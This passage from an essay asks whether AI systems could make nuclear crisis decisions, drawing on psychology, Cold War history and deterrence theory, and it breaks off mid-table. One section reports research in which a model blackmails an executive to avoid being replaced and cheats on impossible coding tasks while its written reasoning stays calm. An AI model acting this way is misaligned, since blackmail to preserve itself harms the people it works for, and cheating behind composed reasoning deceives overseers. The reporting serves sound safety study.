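Language models have no careers, but their training text includes more memoirs, campaign histories and official inquiries than any officer could read in a lifetime. Officers also depend on second-hand experience. Klein's fire commanders learned partly by imagining fires and talking about them, and Sjøgren suggests war games and military history as ways to train intuition when full-scale exercises cost too much. Mattis wrote in *Call Sign Chaos* (2019) that nobody's personal experience is broad enough to rely on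 without reading. So it would be odd to dismiss what a model has learned just because it comes from text.

But some of what experts know has never been written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how, but researchers identified the cues by questioning them about particular cases. Some of the cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A model trained on that literature would have missed some cues and might have got others backwards. It could have learned them once the researchers had turned them into a course for new nurses. Armies could question their sergeants about ambushes in the same way, but questioning statesmen about nuclear crises would teach them much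 less if statesmen have had so little chance to acquire the skill.

Games can supply the practice and feedback that text lacks. In 2017 AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess by playing against itself and within hours was outplaying one of the strongest existing programs, whereas a human master needs an estimated 10,000 hours of practice. A machine could learn to move a battalion in a similar way, through simulated battles, because the designers know how far a tank gun can fire and how steep a slope a truck can climb. But to simulate a nuclear crisis, the designers must guess how the other side's leader would respond to a threat, and the machine would learn from that guess.

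Practice in a badly designed game may be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach the wrong lesson "wicked", and gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself. Similarly, if the designers of a crisis game assume that adversaries back down, a machine can win a million games by making threats, whether or not real adversaries would back down.

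Armed forces have begun to compare planning with and without AI. The Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) describes an exercise in Norway in June 2025 in which three teams planned for the same scenario. One used NATO's usual method, another used that method with AI, and the third tried a different approach. The organisers wanted to know how AI affects the planning process and what the participants thought of it. Those findings are useful for training staff officers, but they don't show whose plan would have beaten an enemy.

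Neither text nor games can give a machine the experience of having lived with a decision. A general who once ordered a costly attack may have visited the wounded and written to the parents of the dead. Part of what he gained is information, and he can pass it on in a memoir. A language model doesn't automatically gain even that much from its own advice. Unless its developer retrains it or gives it some form of memory, it will advise the next leader as if the disaster had never happened. (Retraining could correct every copy at once, however, while a general's lessons mostly retire with him.)

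The rest of what he gained is a different attitude to giving the order again, which he can't easily pass on. Horowitz and Stam's results offer some support for the idea that this attitude matters. Leaders who had served without seeing combat were among the most willing to fight. They had experienced drill, manuals and exercises but not danger, which is roughly what a machine gets from text and games. The parallel is loose, because a developer can train a model to be cautious, which nobody could do with a leader like the Kaiser. If a lack of combat experience were enough to rule out machines altogether, it would also rule out many elected leaders. Of the US presidents who have taken office since 1993, only George W. Bush had served in the armed forces, and he never saw combat.

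## What emotion contributes

Experience teaches partly through emotion, as when a commander dreads repeating an order that went badly. Defenders of human decision-makers think emotion also helps people choose, holds them back from terrible acts, and lets them refuse terrible orders. Their critics reply that soldiers have massacred villagers out of fear and rage, and that a machine would feel neither.

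### Gut feelings in a card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. They scored well on intelligence tests but showed little emotion and made disastrous life choices. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes offering one of them two dates for his next visit. The man spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man agreed.

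Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Someone who has suffered from a choice has a trace of the same bodily reaction, such as a tight stomach, when considering a similar one. The reaction, which can go unnoticed, marks the option as bad, so the person can reject it without analysing it fully. On this view, a commander who feels sick at a plan may be drawing on how similar plans turned out.

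Damasio's group at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws from four decks. In two of them every card pays $100, but occasional penalties add up to $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250 for every ten cards from these decks. In the other two every card pays $50, but the penalties add up to $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250. The game stops after 100 cards.

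Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, report that healthy players began to sweat measurably in the seconds before drawing from a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, before they could explain which were which. Patients with the brain damage sweated after wins and losses but not before a risky draw. They kept choosing the bad decks, even after several patients had worked out that the decks were bad.

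Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than the Iowa researchers had found. The Iowa group had asked open questions, such as what was going on in the game. Maia and McClelland had 20 students rate each deck and estimate its winnings, first after 20 cards and then after every ten more. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could already name a good deck, and most could give figures to justify the choice. If anything, the students' answers were better than their play. Healthy players' choices could therefore be explained without an unconscious bodily signal.

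Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis never depended on whether the players' knowledge was conscious. Their main evidence was that some patients knew the right answer and still didn't act on it, and Maia and McClelland had not tested patients. But there is another explanation for the patients' choices. The large losses in one of the bad decks come late, so the deck looks good at first. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that people with this brain damage can be poor at abandoning a choice that used to pay. In 2005 the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses came early, and such patients then did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues hold that the signal to abandon a choice is itself emotional, which may be true but makes the hypothesis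 very hard to refute.

Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine can play this game well. A program that keeps a running average of what each deck has paid, and occasionally tries every deck, will settle on the good ones. The average guides its choices as Damasio thinks emotion guides people's. Language models can have a problem like the patients', though. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues gave small models a similar gambling game. One model reasoned correctly about the best strategy 87% of the time, but even then it usually picked whichever option had paid best so far.

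Emotion can also make choices worse. The day before he agonised over his appointment, Damasio's patient drove to the laboratory on an icy road. A driver ahead of him skidded, panicked, braked and slid into a ditch, but the patient drove calmly over the same patch of ice. In a 2005 experiment by Baba Shiv and colleagues, players could repeatedly bet a dollar on a coin toss that paid $2.50 if they won. Healthy players grew cautious after losing, while patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion kept betting and earned more. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotion is sometimes useful and sometimes disruptive. A commander has no simple way to tell which it is when making a particular decision.

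### The nuclear taboo

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that American leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945 partly because they came to see this as wrong, whatever its military value. Fear of retaliation can't be the whole explanation, since the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where it lost 58,000 people to an enemy that had none.

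Revulsion at atomic weapons appeared almost immediately. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which implies that it was constraining them.

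Ordinary Americans may not hold a real taboo against using nuclear weapons, because many more of them support it when told it would save American lives. Slovic and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, gave 2,957 American adults a mock news article about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the ground war or end it by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. When the article didn't mention American deaths, about one in seven chose the bomb. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, half were willing to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to prevent them.

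However, reading an article in an online survey is very different from giving the order, and about 70% of all the choices were still for the ground war. Slovic and colleagues also attribute the restraint in Korea and Vietnam to several motives, including memories of Hiroshima, fear of war with the Soviet Union and China, and worry about seeming racist for bombing another Asian people. Because revulsion and prudence both favored restraint, historians can't easily separate their effects.

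Engineers can fairly easily ban a machine from using nuclear weapons first by leaving out that option, and the machine then can't choose it, however many casualties are expected. But a government that relies on nuclear deterrence wants a reluctance that only an extreme threat could overcome, rather than an absolute ban, and nobody has worked out how to specify that. Training on human writing, which contains a great deal of horror at nuclear war, doesn't guarantee this reluctance either, since some language models have readily used nuclear weapons in simulated crises.

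### Reagan in the autumn of 1983

In October 1983 President Reagan watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to keep a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war.

The next month NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials seem to have feared that it was cover for a real attack, and Soviet forces in East Germany and Poland put nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody ought to tell them nobody intended it. Over the following months he received reports of the Soviet fear about Able Archer, some of them from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain. In January 1984 Reagan gave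 a conciliatory speech, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles.

Reagan learned little from the film that he hadn't already heard in briefings. It seems to have made him take the information more seriously, as those who defend emotion's role in judgement would expect. He had disliked nuclear weapons for years, though, and American missiles began arriving in West Germany only days after the film was broadcast to the public. His feelings affected his diplomacy over several years, so the episode doesn't show how he would have acted with ten minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

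Fear also created whatever danger there was during Able Archer, though historians disagree about how much there was. A frightened leader wants to escape the threat. Fear will restrain him if holding back looks safest, as it seems to have done in the Cuban missile crisis, but it may push him to strike first if he believes the other side is about to attack.

### Refusing an order

In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet government detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building in Moscow, with tens of thousands of people outside. The plotters ordered special forces to prepare to storm the building, including Alpha, the KGB's anti-terrorist unit. By their own later accounts, Alpha's officers looked at the crowd, concluded that an assault would be a bloodbath and refused to take part. The coup collapsed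 the next day.

Conscience was probably only one of their reasons. In January Alpha had helped storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania, where Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians. Gorbachev then denied having ordered the attack, and the men felt he had left them to take the blame. By August they also had reason to doubt that the plotters would win. Still, feeling used is a human reaction too, and it may have saved many lives.

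Most soldiers obey orders. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a battalion of nearly 500 German reserve policemen whose commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of a Polish village in 1942. The commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped forward. Armed forces also discourage doubt. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and eventually discharged him.

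But the argument from refusal doesn't depend on people being brave or kind on average. Anyone who wants to fire on a crowd needs hundreds of people to cooperate, and a few refusals at the right moment can be enough to stop him. If he has machines, he needs only the few people who control them to cooperate. This is why Amodei worries about an army of drones.

Developers could train a machine to refuse as well. Language models already decline many requests, and a model that had learned never to fire on unarmed crowds might be more dependable than Browning's policemen. But somebody with control of a model can retrain it or load another, whereas the plotters of 1991 could not have replaced Alpha's officers with obedient ones overnight. Making the refusal hard to remove would solve that problem, but few generals would buy a weapon that might refuse a lawful order by mistake in the middle of a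 battle.

### Soldiers without anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot has no need to protect itself. A soldier who isn't sure whether an approaching man is armed may shoot to be safe, but a robot can wait and find out, at the risk of being destroyed. It won't take revenge for a dead friend. It also won't ignore evidence that contradicts earlier assumptions, a human tendency that Arkin thinks contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake about the Iranian airliner. A robot working beside soldiers could also report their crimes.

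He relies heavily on a survey that the US Army's medical service carried out in Iraq in 2006, covering 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, for instance by kicking them or damaging their property when there was no need. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians as those with low levels.

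These figures are bad, and they come from a professional army with lawyers and courts martial. People are also more likely to hide such things than to invent them. The figures don't show that anger caused the mistreatment, because the angriest soldiers may also have seen the most fighting. They also don't show that a robot would do better, since it might spare everyone it recognised as a civilian and still kill a farmer because it mistook his shovel for a rifle. Arkin claims only that robots could one day do better than human soldiers in limited situations, and the survey suggests that the human standard is rather low.

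Anger may also be a problem among senior leaders. In *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*, Post, Slovic and McDermott asked people to imagine a major military escalation by an adversary against the United States. In their military sample, 89% expected to feel high levels of anger and only 29% expected high levels of fear, so at least 60% expected strong anger without strong fear.

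That matters because frightened people tend to think bad outcomes are likely and avoid gambles, while angry people tend to think them unlikely and take gambles. If restraint depends on fear, most of these respondents expected to have too little of it just when they would need it. But people are not very good at predicting their own feelings, and an officer may find it easier to admit to anger than to fear. A real president who learned that missiles were coming might well be terrified.

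### Numbness and other errors

Compassion also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, even though one child trapped in a well can move a whole country. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing. In the Iran survey, some respondents had the option of a bomb that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others had the option of one that would kill 2 million, twenty times as many. When the article left out American deaths, the share choosing the bomb was nearly the same in both groups, at 13.8% for the smaller bomb and 14.8% for the larger one.

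People did notice the difference when they saw both bombs together. Among respondents who had first seen only the larger bomb, support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40% once the smaller one was also available. One of them said that it was "kind of like a bargain". Respondents who had started with the smaller bomb barely changed their overall support when the larger one was added. A staff officer or a program that drafts a president's list of options could make a terrible option look reasonable by including a much worse one.

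To counter numbness, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested in 1981 implanting the nuclear launch codes beside a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person with his own hands before he could kill millions. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were appalled, because having to do this might distort the president's judgement and he might never press the button. Fisher thought the president would understand what he was doing only if he felt the horror of killing someone.

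A program that gives every death the same weight treats 2 million deaths as twenty times as bad as 100,000. A language model might instead reproduce people's numbness to large death tolls, because it has learned from people who write at length about one victim and only briefly about a million. Researchers could test this by giving models the same survey.

Some of the errors have causes other than emotion. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, reviews four biases that she thinks make nuclear decisions worse, especially under rulers whose advisers are afraid to contradict them. Leaders are overconfident, and in simulated war games the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. They underestimate how long a plan will take and how much it will cost, as when Putin expected to defeat Ukraine in three days. They trust a coherent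 story over better evidence. They also focus on one value, usually the safety of their own citizens, and neglect all the others. She adds that after an attack the desire for vengeance could lead to retaliation before anyone has thought through the consequences.

McDermott nevertheless opposes giving these decisions to AI. She argues that it has no conscience or empathy, and that it copies past human decisions, which have often turned out badly in war. She would use it for training and simulations, and would have leaders work through a checklist in a crisis. Her claim about copying is too simple, because a system that copied past decisions would also copy every decision since 1945 not to use nuclear weapons. Developers can also change how a model behaves after it has been trained on text, although it is an open question whether they can reliably remove overconfidence.

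### What machines have instead

A person who fears nuclear war has an unpleasant feeling, has the concept of fear, and acts more cautiously. These normally occur together in people, but they can occur separately. For example, a psychiatrist can recognise a patient's fear and predict what it will make him do without being afraid herself.

A machine can have a state that serves some of the functions of an emotion without having the concept of that emotion or, presumably, feeling it. Arkin and his colleague Patrick Ulam gave a simulated robot a form of guilt that was just a number. It rose when the robot's weapons did more damage than expected, and as it passed certain levels, the robot lost the use of some of its weapons. The robot therefore became more restrained after causing harm, as one would want a guilty soldier to.

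Language models have elaborate internal representations of emotion that nobody designed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. By comparing the model's internal activity across the stories, they found a pattern for each emotion. The patterns respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, strengthened the pattern for "terrified".

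The researchers then strengthened or weakened these patterns to see whether the model would behave differently. In one test, the model runs a company's email. The messages show that the company is about to replace the model and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him.

| Change to the model's internal activity | How often it chose blackmail |
|---|---|
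| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

Other results also resemble human psychology. A little extra anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which threw away its leverage. Weakening the pattern for nervousness led to more blackmail and fewer moral doubts, roughly as people who believe that fear restrains behaviour would predict. However, in a separate test, strengthening the pattern for calm made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, which would be a serious fault in an adviser to a head of government.

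In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, strengthening "desperate" raised the model's rate of cheating from about 5% at the lowest setting to about 70% at the highest. This is the most worrying result for anyone who takes advice from such a model, because its written reasoning could remain composed while it cheated, leaving an official with no sign that anything was wrong.

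Unlike human emotions, these patterns involve no bodily changes such as a racing heart. The model uses the same patterns for itself, for the user and for characters in a story. They also seem to track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news can stay upset for days. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may call up the emotion again from the earlier text when needed. The experiments cover one model, and the blackmail test used an early version because the finished one too often recognised that it was being tested. None of the experiments involved a military decision. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything.

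Ordinary text can influence a model in similar ways, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023) found that adding a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" often improved models' answers. Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people, on which scores run from 20 to 80. Its score rose from about 31 to 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, including combat, and fell to 44 after it read relaxation exercises. The questionnaire didn't measure the effect on decisions. Before relying on a model in a crisis, a government could test whether tone changes its recommendation by giving it the same intelligence in a flat report and in a frantic one.

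Some machines now have something corresponding to emotion, so the better objection is that nobody has shown that their states work as human emotions do at their best. Truman's horror was tied to the deaths of real people, while a model's desperation may be tied to running out of time on a task. Developers are also only beginning to learn how to adjust such states without causing new problems.

Researchers can study what emotion contributes to these decisions without knowing whether machines feel. Biologists don't need to know what it is like to be a rat to find out whether the smell of a cat makes rats give up food. Similarly, researchers can strengthen a model's "afraid" pattern and count how often the model recommends a strike. They can even test the claim that only felt dread will hold somebody back in an unforeseen crisis, because it predicts that machines without feelings will do worse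 than people in such a crisis.

Feeling matters in itself only for the moral objection. Someone who agrees with Fisher that a president should have to face one death before causing millions may think that only something that can feel horror should give the order, even if an AI would give it less often than a person would.

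## Understanding an adversary and being believed

To get out of a crisis without fighting, a leader has to see how his own acts look to the other side, and he has to be believed both when he promises restraint and when he refuses to give way. A leader who dreads nuclear war may not notice that his opponent dreads it too. Understanding an opponent seems to require empathy, so people who want to keep machines out of these decisions often cite the need for it. Credibility is more awkward for their argument, because a person who can always change his mind does not make very convincing threats.

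### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a trap that two peaceful states can fall into. One of them feels unsafe and buys missiles to protect itself. Its neighbour can't tell whether the missiles are for defence or attack, so it buys some too. The first state then takes the neighbour's missiles as proof that it was right to worry, and both states end up less safe after spending a lot of money.

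In *The Security Dilemma* (2008), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler divide the problem into interpreting the other side's intentions and choosing how to respond. A government that mistakes a frightened neighbour for an aggressor may provoke the war it was trying to avoid, while one that makes the opposite mistake may be unprepared for an attack.

Booth and Wheeler call the ability leaders need here "security dilemma sensibility". Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in a policy brief in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), define it as being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognising that one's own actions may have helped to cause that fear. The second is probably harder. Most governments can imagine that an enemy is nervous, but they find it difficult to believe that they are the cause, since they know they don't intend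 to attack.

### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he couldn't understand why. At a meeting that day, which he secretly recorded, he said it was as if the United States had suddenly put such missiles in Turkey, and that doing so would be very dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pointed out that the United States had already put missiles there. Fifteen American Jupiter missiles stood in Turkey, within range of Moscow.

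Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had reasons to feel threatened. Far more American missiles could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet missiles could reach the United States, and the United States had backed the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before. He wanted to even the balance and protect Cuba, his ally. But he misjudged how Washington would see missiles that arrived in secret, after Soviet officials had promised they were sending no offensive weapons.

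Kennedy worried at first that Moscow would not take him seriously. In his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, he wrote that he had been most concerned that the Soviet government might not correctly understand American "will and determination". That evening he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. Two days later Khrushchev condemned it as an act of aggression leading towards nuclear war, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010).

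On 26 October Khrushchev changed his tone. The *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962) contains a private message in which he told Kennedy that he seemed to have some understanding of the situation and some sense of responsibility. Further on, he compared the two of them to men pulling on a rope with a knot in it, the knot of war, until neither could untie it. He suggested that Soviet forces would have no reason to be in Cuba if Kennedy promised not to invade. The full text took about eleven hours to get from the embassy in Moscow to Washington. (The two governments set up a hotline the following year.)

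The next day, Moscow radio broadcast another letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*. In it, Khrushchev praised Kennedy for agreeing to keep their ships apart. He also wanted the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and asked why Americans should object to missiles 90 miles from their coast when they had put their own in a country bordering the Soviet Union.

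Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed a trade because it would look like abandoning an ally under pressure. Kennedy thought most people would consider it fair. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, argued that Khrushchev could accept less, as long as he could say he had saved Cuba from an invasion.

Kennedy used both ideas. In his *Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), which he released to the press, he offered to lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba in return for the removal of the Soviet missiles. The same evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept this secret.

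Kennedy could not easily break his public promise not to invade Cuba. Nobody could hold him to his secret promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and when Dobrynin brought a letter stating it, Robert Kennedy handed it back. Khrushchev had to rely on the president's word and on his own ability to embarrass Kennedy by revealing the bargain. But secrecy also made the concession possible, because it kept Kennedy from looking weak to his allies or to voters. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963.

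Empathy may deserve less credit than it usually gets for Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that, before he learned of Kennedy's offer on Turkey, Khrushchev had already told his colleagues they would have to retreat. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko emphasises both men's experience of war. Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War and Kennedy had fought in it. When Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, hinted at a nuclear strike, Khrushchev was horrified. Each man's own fear may have done as much to end the crisis as his insight into the other's. Still, Kennedy didn't know that Khrushchev was about to retreat, and his offer made retreating easier.

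Robert Kennedy drew the lesson about empathy himself in the last chapter of *Thirteen Days* (1969), which is about the importance of "placing ourselves in the other country's shoes". But the book's editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that it had hidden how explicit the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was. Many American officials believed that President Kennedy had won by refusing to trade, and a machine trained on books about the crisis published before 1989 would have reproduced their error.

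Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines of 1962 might have chosen to launch. That is possible, but the generals who were pressing Kennedy to bomb Cuba had been trained on the same doctrines. The comparison therefore favours Kennedy over his generals as much as it favours people over machines.

### What happened aboard B-59

On 27 October American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Their crews didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire it, and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saved the world by refusing to agree.

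The witnesses' accounts differ. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, gave one account in a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries, and American searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down.

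Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on board, remembered the outburst happening under water. In his account, published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky ordered an officer to get the torpedo ready and shouted that the crew would die but sink them all. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Two other crew members also recalled that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared and then changed his mind, according to Peace News.

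Neither Ketov nor Orlov saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in 1997, and mentioned neither a nuclear order nor anything he had done to stop one. He said that aircraft had flown 20 to 30 metres overhead and fired more than 300 shells, and that a captain might have dived by instinct and never learned that the aircraft were shooting past him. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 leaves the incident out, but the commanders had good reason to hide it. Radchenko calls the story "contradictory oral history". He says in Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024) that he had hoped files Russia declassified in 2022 would clear it up, but he found nothing about it in them.

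If Ketov is roughly right, Arkhipov understood what the Americans were trying to tell him when his captain was too shocked to see it. A machine might have interpreted the signals well, since a searchlight wouldn't have dazzled or frightened it. The Americans had sent Moscow a notice explaining their signals, though it apparently never reached the submarines. But a machine ordered to fire when attacked would have had explosions and gunfire as evidence of an attack. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway also helped as much as anybody's judgement, which is uncomfortable for the argument.

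### Help with empathy

In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2024), Holmes and Wheeler say they think that AI lacks emotional intelligence and doesn't learn from experience as people do. According to Scimex's summary of their view, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, it also can't feel fear or trust. They still argue that AI could improve leaders' security dilemma sensibility by searching historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and by giving an unemotional account of an adversary's possible motives. They therefore think AI should complement human judgement rather than replace it.

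An aide could give a model the intelligence on an adversary's mobilisation and ask what a frightened government would do next, what an aggressive one would do, and which observations would distinguish the two. An angry president is unlikely to ask these questions, and his advisers may be afraid to raise them.

Holmes and Wheeler support their argument with thought experiments on the Cuban crisis and on Able Archer, the 1983 exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials, but these can't show that a leader would listen. Bundy reminded Kennedy of the Jupiters in seconds, without a computer, but Kennedy still had to accept that Khrushchev could reasonably object to them. A machine can list ways a leader's own acts may have frightened the enemy, but the leader has to be willing to take the list seriously. The leader could also use it to work out how to frighten the enemy more.

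A model that readily produces sympathetic explanations for an adversary's behaviour could be dangerous too, because it would have produced some for Hitler's in 1938. Its usefulness depends on whether it can tell fear from aggression, and researchers have only begun to test how well models predict what opponents will do.

Some diplomats already use such tools. Vaswani reports in *AI can analyze a crisis. It can't broker peace* that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has built a diplomatic "second brain" from open-source software. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* predicts that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining.

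### Meeting face to face

Holmes and Wheeler warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy, in which leaders often build trust by meeting. Holmes argued more fully in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018) that insincerity is easier to hide in a letter than in person, where expressions and tone of voice are hard to control. He also thinks that the brain partly simulates what another person is doing and feeling, so leaders who meet can learn about each other's intentions in a way that cables don't allow. One of his cases is the series of meetings between Reagan and Gorbachev that began in 1985.

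The neuroscience behind this is disputed. Holmes relies on mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing. Even if these cells help people recognise that someone is reaching for a cup, that is weak evidence that they help people judge whether he will keep a treaty.

Leaders have also misread each other badly in person. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler could be relied upon when he had given his word. Six months later Hitler broke his word and occupied Prague. Kennedy and Khrushchev met only once, in Vienna in June 1961, and Khrushchev seems to have come away thinking that Kennedy was weak. Some historians believe this encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba. The two men then settled the crisis without meeting, through go-betweens and letters, which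 a language model can analyse.

Experiments have had similar results. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 participants and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most participants were judging strangers, though, whereas leaders usually know a good deal about each other.

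Imagining oneself in the other person's place doesn't seem to help much either. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley report 25 experiments on whether telling people to do this helped them judge what others thought or felt. It didn't consistently help, and if anything it made people slightly less accurate. Talking to the other person did help. This is decent support for diplomacy, at least with an adversary who has some reason to be honest.

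### Why a threat persuades

A leader can understand his opponent perfectly and still fail to deter him. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if the other side believes it, and that carrying out a threat often hurts the side that made it. A state that launches nuclear weapons at another nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return, so its opponent may well assume that a threat to launch them is a bluff.

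One way to be believed is to make backing down hard. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, and the enemy can see that. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, unless the other driver has done the same and neither can swerve.

Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by sending warships to stop the other side's ships, because somebody may fire without orders. A War on the Rocks essay on Schelling and AI points out that states can end up at war this way without intending to.

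The threatened government should care about how much its choice changes the risk of a nuclear attack. For example, it might stand firm unless doing so raises that risk by more than 10 percentage points.

| Who controls the weapons | Chance of attack if the government stands firm | Chance of attack if it backs down | Added risk | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader who is probably bluffing | 5% | 0% | 5 points | Stand firm |
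| A reliable machine | 60% | 1% | 59 points | Back down |
| A machine that often fires by mistake | 60% | 55% | 5 points | Stand firm |

The unreliable machine is far more dangerous than the bluffing leader, but it gives the government no better reason to back down.

### Testing automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more persuasive when a machine would carry it out. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.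 In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed his order.

| Participants | Believed chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO acts | Support for NATO action | Believed chance of a nuclear launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
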